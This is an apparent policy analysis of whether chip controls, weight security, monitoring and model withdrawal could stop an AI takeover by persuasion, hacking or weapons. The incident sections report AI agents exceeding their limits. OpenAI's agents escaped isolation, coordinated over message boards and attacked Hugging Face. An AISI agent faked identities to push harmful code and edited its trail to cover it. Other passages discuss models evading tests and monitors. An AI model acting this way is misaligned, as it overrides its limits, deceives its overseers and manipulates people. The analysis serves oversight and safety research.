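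Less compute would also weaken the persuasion only gradually. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it wrote about 435 tokens per conversation, a sixth of the usual number. It moved opinion by 4.2 percentage points less than without those limits but still matched the coached debaters. Its slower replies may account for part of the drop.

Listeners' time is much scarcer than computing time. If a million people each talked for 14 minutes, the median in the first of the 2026 experiments, they would spend about 233,000 hours in total, or more than 110 years of full-time work for one person.

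### Small campaigns and ordinary businesses

Puri estimated how much compute past fraud and disinformation campaigns would need. He counted the text, images and speech in each campaign, then used a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, to measure the compute for generating such material. For text, he considered models with 2 to 30 billion weights. He ran many random trials within plausible ranges, then widened the results by a factor of ten in each direction to allow for missing steps and more efficient software.

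Ten V100s would be more than enough for every campaign, even by the upper estimate, and Puri says a buyer could get them on eBay for thousands of dollars. Together they have a total processing performance of roughly 20,000, about one six-hundredth of the American threshold.

One simulation matched the scale of a network of about 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that sent some 65,000 posts about the Brexit referendum in two weeks. Puri's inputs imply a total between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP before he widened the range. A million conversations with an 8-billion-weight model would take at least 60 times as much, mainly because they involve far more text. The number of posts doesn't measure how many voters changed their minds, though Puri says the network is thought to have influenced the vote.

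Puri's claim that ordinary workloads need more compute than any of the campaigns holds for only some of those he profiled:

| Workload | Puri's estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10^18 to 10^19 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Recognizing objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Screening a 1,000-person organization's email for fraud for a day | 10^14 to 10^15 |
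| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call center | 10^13 to 10^14 |

The last two are smaller than the Brexit-sized campaign. The email estimate is probably too low, because Puri reports 800,000 tokens but the volumes he lists multiply to 10 million. The corrected figure would still only reach the bottom of the campaign's range. A threshold set to cover the botnet would therefore also cover the protein researchers and the recommendation engine, but it might not cover the call center.

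A simpler argument supports his conclusion that a strict hardware threshold would block legitimate users. The compute needed to run a chatbot depends on the model and the number of tokens, whatever the words mean. A bank whose chatbot answers a million customers therefore uses about as much compute as a propagandist who runs the same model to persuade a million voters, if the conversations are equally long. A limit on running compute low enough to stop the propagandist would also stop the bank, and there are many more companies like the bank than propagandists.

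Puri also considers the reply that compute limits at least keep harmful campaigns small. He accepts this for automated drone swarms and mass surveillance, which become more dangerous as they grow, but doubts it for disinformation, because a campaign the size of the Brexit network is already cheap. Compute limits might somewhat limit an AI campaign that involves speaking with everyone in a country every day, but they would hardly limit one that needs only a few thousand people.

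### Breaking into networks

AISI tests AI models' hacking on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, as many as an AI would write in 40,000 of the persuasive conversations.

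AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the first complete success. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. At the newer version's success rate, one takeover of the simulated network requires at most about 170 million tokens.

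Attempting a cyberattack with an AI model is inexpensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices an attempt of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two, both open-weight models, were weaker than Claude, and on average neither got past the halfway point.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). By the rule of thumb, 100 million tokens would take about 10^19 FLOP, a quarter of what an 8-billion-weight model needs for a million conversations. The true figure may be lower, because token counts for software agents often include earlier text, and the operator can store and reuse the results of processing it.

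More tokens make an attack more likely to succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave models 10 to 50 times their usual token budgets. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

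Given this pattern, an attacker who loses some chips will still succeed, but less often. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which would be a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the tokens double. If a regulator halved the attacker's token budget for each attempt, the success rate would fall from 30 percent to a little under 25. Bringing it down to 5 percent would require cutting the token budget by a factor of 25.

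A better model can also succeed without the extra tokens. AISI's set of narrower tasks includes six that would take a human expert at least eight hours each, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, only as much text as 1,000 persuasive conversations. Preventing someone from training such a model would limit these attacks more than restricting the chips it runs on afterward.

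AISI's ranges were easier than real networks in ways unrelated to compute. Mythos Preview began with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A larger token budget might have helped, as it did on AISI's tasks. But extra tokens can only help a model find flaws that exist, so fixing those flaws may protect against cyberattack more than restricting chips would.

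An AI that tried to take over through hacking would have to attack far more than one small network. Suppose it made one attempt of 100 million tokens on each of 10,000 networks. With a model like V4-Pro, that would take about 10^23 FLOP, or 17 days on 330 B200s at the effective speed assumed earlier. On 16 H100s, it would take more than two years. A million persuasive conversations with the same model would take two days on those 16 H100s.

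A very strict limit on chips would therefore hinder mass hacking more than mass persuasion. This comparison depends on the figures of 10,000 networks and a million people, and nobody knows how many of either a takeover would need. A hacking model might also get around the limit by running on the machines it had broken into, if they had suitable chips.

### Weapons

An AI could pursue a weapons-led takeover by advising people who make weapons, by running specialized design software, or by controlling the weapons itself. Advice takes the least compute, and a laboratory trial suggests that compute may matter little.

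*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study run from June to August 2025. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model how a biologist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

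Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. If all 77 had used that many, their total would have been about 108 million, roughly the budget for one attempt on AISI's simulated network. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task that enough people completed for the researchers to check this.

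So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with access to models got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a combined analysis, their estimated chance of completing a typical task was 1.4 times that of the internet group (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). Newer models may help more, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case.

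The trial is better evidence about what makes the work difficult. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because technique is easier to learn by watching. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, so the trial did not measure how hard it would be for a real group to obtain these without attracting attention.

Specialized biological models can take little compute to train and run. The American executive order that required reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster at the current American chip threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak, could do that much training in about four days. By Puri's estimate, predicting a protein's structure takes at most about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, about the same as one conversation with the 405-billion-weight model.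 Such predictions are mostly useful for medicine, but the figure gives a sense of how much computation running a biological model takes.

Puri points out that even if a language model could produce the structure of a virus, someone would still need a laboratory to make it. Companies that sell DNA and laboratory equipment can refuse a suspicious customer, however little computing that customer has used.

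Armed drones need their own chips to recognize objects. Puri's estimate for autonomous driving assumes eight cameras per vehicle, one image per second from each, and 80 billion FLOP per image. For 10,000 vehicles, that is 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of three B200s. At 30 images per second from each camera, the fleet would need about 85 B200s. These figures leave out navigation and planning, so a working fleet would need more. But the computation could run on small chips inside the drones, which a rule about large data centers would not cover.

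Ten thousand armed drones also require motors, batteries, explosives and assembly factories. An AI could avoid building these things if an army gave it control of an existing fleet, but the obstacle then would be that the army has to choose to do so.

### What the routes need besides chips

If every activity uses the same model, the computation needed depends more on the activity's scale than on its route. The table's figures are based on the 49 billion weights that V4-Pro applies to each token. They show only how much computation each activity would take, and V4-Pro might be unable to do some of the tasks.

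| Activity | Tokens | FLOP on a model like V4-Pro | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive conversation | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^14 | Someone willing to talk |
| Eight weeks of laboratory advice to one novice, at most | 1.4 million | 1.4 × 10^17 | A laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| One expert-length hacking task, at AISI's lower limit | 2.5 million | 2.5 × 10^17 | A target with a flaw the model can exploit |
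| One attempt on AISI's simulated company network | 100 million | 10^19 | Access to a weakly defended network |
| A million persuasive conversations | 2.5 billion | 2.5 × 10^20 | A million people willing to talk |

Persuasion takes little compute to run, but so do cyberattacks and advice on making weapons. A million conversations cost as much as 25 attempts to break into one small network, and advising a would-be weapon maker for two months costs less than either. At this stage, no plausible limit on chips would stop any of these activities without also stopping a great deal of ordinary business.

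The routes differ mostly in the materials and access they require. A government can license dangerous materials, and a company can patch its network and watch for intruders. These barriers remain even when the attacker has plenty of compute, which is why the novices in the laboratory mostly failed and GPT-6 Astra did not get into the hardened systems. Persuasion requires an audience instead, and AI companies work hard to give their models one. The deployer can cut off the model's access to that audience, but while the model is in service, there may be no later barrier comparable to a locked laboratory.

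Persuasion can also overcome the other barriers. A laboratory technician who trusts a model can supply the hands-on skill that the novices lacked, and an employee can supply the network access that AISI gave its models at the start. Winning over either person would take almost no computation, though nobody has shown that a model could do it reliably.

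## Whether a model already in use can be stopped

A model that gains power through conversation needs people to talk to, and whoever runs the model can cut off its access to them. The developer can do this while the model runs only on the developer's servers. Once someone steals the weights, the developer publishes them, or the model copies itself elsewhere, the developer can no longer stop every copy.

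### Security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee or seizing the site by force. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use the five levels to describe how closely developers should guard their weights.

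| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
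| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave it |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still in development, and may include cutting systems off from outside networks |

Developers rarely disclose which security level they have reached. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-leader of a task force on SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. This was an informal guess and is now a year and a half old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some developers have committed to resisting criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts one or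 two leaks of leading models before mid-2024.

Anthropic has published more about its security plans than most companies. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (updated October 2026) aims for strong protection against "most attackers" but does not promise a particular level against future ones. The company has built a prototype of an isolated research environment and plans to run some models in isolation soon. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of large research teams, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critical review, reports that Google DeepMind recommends SL2 to SL4 for different levels of ability, and criticizes a lack of detail.

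The first *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, includes requirements far from current practice. Leading developers can probably protect their weights from ordinary criminals, but there is no public evidence that any of them could stop a determined state from stealing them.

### Why a guarded model can still persuade

Weight security takes advantage of how large the weights are. RAND assumes that a leading model fills terabytes, so developers can notice or block an attempt to copy it. The text a model sends its users is much smaller. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, or roughly 11 kilobytes. A million such conversations would take up about 11 gigabytes, compared with about 1,000 gigabytes for the weights of a top open model.

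Suppose a developer limited the data leaving its servers so strictly that copying 1,000 gigabytes of model weights would take a year. Almost 90 million persuasive conversations could still leave the servers in that time, so the limit would protect the weights very well but hardly affect persuasion.

RAND states that its levels don't address misuse of a model through its normal interface. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analysis from August 2025, likewise separates such misuse from theft of the weights. Developers rely on classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests or answers, to stop extremists from getting help through the product, and on security to stop them from stealing the weights. Neither defense is designed to stop a misaligned model from manipulating ordinary customers.

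Unauthorized people may be able to use a model even if they don't have its weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began.

The strictest security level, SL5, could reduce a model's audience as a side effect. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at SL5. If it couldn't, SL5 would protect people from persuasion only because the developer would have to take the model out of service.

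### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on very difficult hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products. Most of the activity came from an internal research model. Its agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found flaws in a shared software service that let them exchange messages and reach the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass their tests.

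OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. One of its teams noticed an agent's messages and internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages. By July 8 the agents had set up a new message board and were online again. They entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11, but OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

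Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out the warnings in May and the alarm on July 19.

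The agents ran on OpenAI's machines with OpenAI's permission, so they didn't need to steal their own weights or obtain a chip. Critics of upstream controls are right that chip and weight controls do little about a persuasive model already in service, but the same is true of a hacking model that its developer is running.

AISI had its own incident in the same month, and this one involved an attempt to persuade someone. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

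In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

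The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that separates them from AISI's other systems. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the most the models could do. Some task instructions also wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI can't yet say how far the agent thought it was in a fictional test. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often models behave this way, but it shows that a model can start manipulating strangers without anyone suggesting it.

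Outside experts disagree about what to blame. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasizes the human decisions behind the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried that models from several developers chose unauthorized methods, even though the developers have huge financial incentives to prevent this. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Center, says the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

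AISI ended every agent run within an hour of its alert, although the behavior had begun three days earlier. By contrast, when OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, it removed one means of communication but left the agents free to find another.

### A stolen or escaped copy

If a thief takes the weights, or a model copies itself to outside servers, the developer can no longer switch that copy off or limit what it does. Many safeguards are part of the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. Encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them would prevent this, but that hardware isn't ready.

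A stolen copy would still need an audience, however. People use an assistant through its developer's app, and they would not automatically switch to a copy on a criminal's server. The thief would have to launch a new product or contact people by email and on social networks. The companies that run those services could close the thief's accounts, much as GitHub helped remove what the AISI agent had left on its platform.

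A model that already advises millions of people has a strong reason to stay with its developer, because it could lose those users by leaving. A model that hacks would lose much less, since it can attack a bank's network from any computer with an internet connection. Weight security therefore probably protects people more against a takeover by cyberattack than against one by persuasion. A spare copy might be useful to the persuasive model in case its developer withdrew it, but the copy would be most useful if a friendly government supplied both chips and users.

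Guarding the weights also does not stop a rival from building a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Unlike a thief with the finished weights, the rival would still have to train its own model, so a training cap or a shortage of chips could slow it down.

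### A model with published weights

RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them. Each operator can still restrict or switch off its own copy.

Cloud providers could limit a published model's reach by refusing to run it, and app stores could do so by refusing to carry products built on it. This might work fairly well against mass persuasion, which needs a service that millions of people can find. It would work badly against hacking, where one hidden copy may be enough, or against a copy that a ministry runs on its own servers to advise a few officials.

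Open-weight models also limit what a developer achieves by withdrawing a private one. If the best open-weight models remain only a few months behind, withdrawing a dangerously persuasive model would gain about that much time before people could get a similar model that nobody could recall. The developer should still withdraw it, because a replacement would have to win people's trust from the beginning and might not have the same goals.

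### Limits on where a model can go and how fast it can talk

The remaining controls apply to a model whose weights have not left its developer. After its incident, AISI decided to build finer network controls for its hacking tests and to require a reason each time it gives an agent internet access. OpenAI is also isolating more of its research systems from the internet. Such controls could have kept AISI's agent from contacting the software maintainer and would have made the attack on Hugging Face much harder.

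Network limits are less useful when the people at risk are the model's own users. A deployer can block every website and outgoing email, but the user still has to receive the model's replies. The limits can therefore keep a model from finding new people to influence and from coordinating with other copies of itself, but they don't prevent it from influencing an official who regularly consults it.

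A deployer could also make replies slower and shorter. In the experiments with expert debaters, the AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at roughly human speed and length. Such a limit might be useful in a chatbot that discusses elections with strangers. But it would make a model much less useful for writing software or long reports, so a deployer would probably apply it only to certain subjects. It is far easier to recognize that a conversation is about politics than that it is manipulative.

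Slower replies would limit an AI adviser less if it had years to earn trust. An AI advising a ministry could have a lot of influence with one short recommendation a day. No experiment has tested whether the speed and length of replies affect this kind of influence.

### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

Before a company restricts a model for being too persuasive, it needs a rule for deciding how persuasive is too persuasive. Large developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks treat persuasion quite differently.

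OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion. Its highest level for persuasion described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced it and tracks three categories, none of which is persuasion. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI should still track persuasion, even if it needs a response from society as a whole.

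In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in its upcoming Astra model. The company's framework tracked hacking ability and attached safeguards to it, but it has no level of persuasive ability that would have triggered a similar warning.

OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These match the four main risks in the EU's code of practice, which lets each company that signs it define the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. European law has brought back a category that OpenAI removed from a separate framework of its own, but what this requires in practice depends heavily on the level the company sets.

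Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, with a threshold tied to additional harm "at severe scale". The same update expanded its coverage of misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. A takeover by persuasion would involve both risks, because the model would manipulate people into keeping it running.

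Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. None covers persuasive skill, but the policy recommends that developers whose models pose misalignment risks show that those models lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic also expects the danger from misaligned AI to extend eventually to AI used within governments, which is close to the case of a model advising a ministry. Hacking has no threshold of its own either, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, even though it was the main reason for changes in the company's latest risk report.

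Testing for the propensity to manipulate makes sense for a misaligned model, because a persuasive model that never manipulates anyone is much less dangerous. But a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. A threshold based on persuasive skill would still apply to such a model, unless it also hid its skill. Using both the propensity test and the skill threshold would be safer than using either one alone.

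The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. These gaps matter especially for persuasion, where the evidence is likely to be ambiguous and withdrawing a popular product would be expensive.

### Why manipulation is harder to detect than hacking

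Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote an anonymous AI safety researcher who defended OpenAI's decision. The researcher said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a chemical or biological weapon. This ambiguity is also the main difficulty in monitoring a model after release.

If an agent logs in to a company's server with a stolen password, an investigator can find out whether it had permission by asking the company. Manipulation is harder to identify. Suppose an assistant tells a minister that a new AI system would process pension claims faster and that delaying it would hurt poor families. An honest adviser might write the same sentences. Whether they are manipulative depends on what the assistant is trying to achieve, what it has left out, and perhaps what it told the finance minister the day before.

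The AISI case was easier because the manipulation was meant to get harmful code accepted, and the maintainer could examine the code and reject it, however convincing the messages were. An official who receives a policy recommendation has no comparable test and may find out only years later that it was bad.

False alarms would be a serious problem for any automatic filter. Suppose a company's model has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are manipulative. A filter that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Filters for hacking have the same problem, but investigators can dismiss many of their false alarms by checking whether the user owns the system under attack.

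Under OpenAI's new emergency rule, investigators who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule assumes that they can make such a check. It is sensible for an agent moving through another company's servers. Applied to suspected manipulation, it would lead staff either to pause the model constantly or to dismiss alarms they could not resolve.

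The tests that developers use for their biology filters also have no obvious equivalent for persuasion. Anthropic reports that it used the same eight questions on three generations of these filters, and that its automated attack system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. Such a test requires questions that the model should never answer, and it would be hard to write a similar list for persuasion that did not also forbid a doctor's assistant from urging a patient to stop smoking.

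Filters can fail unnoticed even on subjects where developers agree about what to block. The commentary on Anthropic's August risk report mentions a gap in the company's classifiers that nobody there noticed for eleven months.

Reading a model's reasoning may work better than judging its replies, since a manipulative model can give the same advice as an honest one for a different purpose. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about whether their attack was authorized, and the company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI improved some of them using hindsight from the same incident. A model might also learn to leave its real aims out of its written reasoning.

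However, OpenAI requires this monitoring only when models use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The requirement covers powerful models' tool use in training and testing, and all tool use by models in the Astra class. It would therefore leave out the clearest case of persuasion, in which a model only talks to people.

Comparing conversations could expose an assistant that tells several officials conflicting stories about one another. Anthropic plans by January 2027 to automate investigations that look for patterns across many users, starting with cyberattacks. Extending this to persuasion would mean searching private and perhaps secret conversations, and a government customer might well refuse. A model could also avoid contradicting itself by steering everyone the same way.

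### Taking a model out of service

A developer that can't reliably detect manipulation can still withdraw a model as a precaution. OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading company will sometimes stop work on a valuable system. After the Hugging Face attack, it quarantined the weights of the internal model responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company says these steps came "at significant cost" and delayed its research.

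OpenAI called another halt in September, pausing training of its latest models after further incidents with its agents, the Associated Press reported. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, the company then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence that competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because in each case the company had seen models overstep technical limits. A model that gave excellent advice and slowly gained influence might never cause an incident that engineers could point to.

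None of these steps withdrew a widely used product, either. The public had never used the quarantined model or GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI says the July events did not affect how its products worked. Withdrawing an assistant that millions of people rely on would be harder, partly because many of them would object.

A developer cannot always withdraw a model by shutting down its own servers. RAND counts on-premises deployment, in which another organization runs the model on its own machines, as a separate environment to secure. Armies and ministries have good reason to want this arrangement because it keeps their secrets from the developer. But the developer may then need the customer's cooperation to turn the model off, unless the chips require a license that someone else can refuse to renew.

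Shutting the model down would stop it from saying anything more, but it would not remove the people it had already placed in power or undo the laws it had persuaded them to pass. In persuasion experiments, most of the change in opinion faded within months, so the model would probably lose some of its support. Its former allies could still have their own reasons to keep what they had gained and to bring the model back.

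## Whether the controls survive persuasion aimed at those who maintain them

Upstream controls work only while people keep them in force. A hacking model that needs more chips has to get around the export rules, but a persuasive one might get the rules changed and then use the chips legally. Persuasion may therefore escape the controls both because it requires little of what they withhold and because it can get them lifted.

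### The decisions behind each control

Congress gave the president power over technology exports in a 2018 law, and the president uses it mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce lists the controlled goods, grants or refuses licenses, and alone investigates violations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. The other controls depend on different people.

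| Control | Decisions that keep it working | Who makes them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export rules | Keeping the rule and refusing risky licenses | The president and the Commerce Department, within laws passed by Congress |
| Enforcement of those rules | Paying for inspectors and opening investigations | Congress and the Commerce Department |
| A worldwide cap on training | Adopting it, lowering it as algorithms improve, closing illegal sites | The governments that sign the agreement |
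| Security of model weights | Spending the money and accepting slower work | The developer's executives and staff |
| Limits on a model's use | Restricting or withdrawing a model that customers like | The developer, and sometimes a government |

An export law stays in force until Congress repeals it, but Congress has to fund its enforcement every year, so opponents can weaken the law without repealing it by persuading Congress not to fund inspectors. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security received an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026. The bureau has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. Only eight of its officers worked abroad in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint. The bureau expects 20 by the end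 of 2026 and perhaps 65 a year later, if Congress pays for them.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

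OpenAI (2026) attributes the reversal to feedback from some of those subscribers, who wanted more time to adjust and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On January 29, 2026, the company announced it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1 percent of users, or 100,000 in every 100 million, still chose it each day. The figure may understate how many people were attached to the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

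Two small studies looked at the first protest. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most users thought. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, found attachment in 78 percent of 74 Japanese posts and 38 percent of 76 English ones, all from the first 48 hours. Naito argues, plausibly, that attachment shortens the time a developer or regulator has to intervene. The posts show how users felt, but they don't show whether those feelings would stop a regulator.

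OpenAI had some reason to want users to move on from GPT-4o. It had rolled back an April 2025 update that made the model too flattering, and it presented GPT-5 as an improvement on "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", as Wu notes. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern in itself. But OpenAI never described GPT-4o as a threat to human control, and a company that believed its model was trying to gain power might ignore much louder protests.

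Users also had ordinary complaints. Across 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, Wu found people questioning whether the new model was an adequate replacement and whether the company had acted reasonably. A company facing such complaints would struggle to tell whether customers are defending a useful product or a model that has manipulated them.

OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, about six months after its first attempt. Three days before the deadline, *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) announced a new campaign and called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but the company kept to its date. By then OpenAI had used the earlier feedback to adjust the personality of its newer models, so some of what people liked about GPT-4o probably survived in them. That would matter if the trait people liked were also the dangerous one.

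A government withdrew another model much faster. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its new model, Claude Fable 5, apparently because there was a way around the model's safeguards. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the model launched on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. Few people could have come to depend on it in three days, whereas GPT-4o had been the default for almost 15 months. This suggests that a model becomes harder to withdraw the longer it stays in service, although the cases also differ in other ways, since Fable 5 was withdrawn under a government order and GPT-4o by a product decision.

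### How quickly chip policy changes

American chip policy has changed direction repeatedly since January 2025, mostly without a vote in Congress. In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule by issuing a press release, without formally repealing the rule. After the department had gone a year without enforcing it, GAO concluded that the press release was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

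In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to companies in which blacklisted firms own at least half. About six weeks later, it suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Miller & Chevalier attributes the suspension to trade talks with China.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Previously, it presumed it would refuse a license. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on the day it was published, because the export law lets the bureau change such rules without advance notice or public comment.

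The rule on renting chips tightened policy again in November 2026. The bureau's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed. The bureau also now maintains, despite its own earlier advice, that a rule from October 2023 had banned these rentals all along, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Officials can therefore make a control stricter or looser by reinterpreting its wording.

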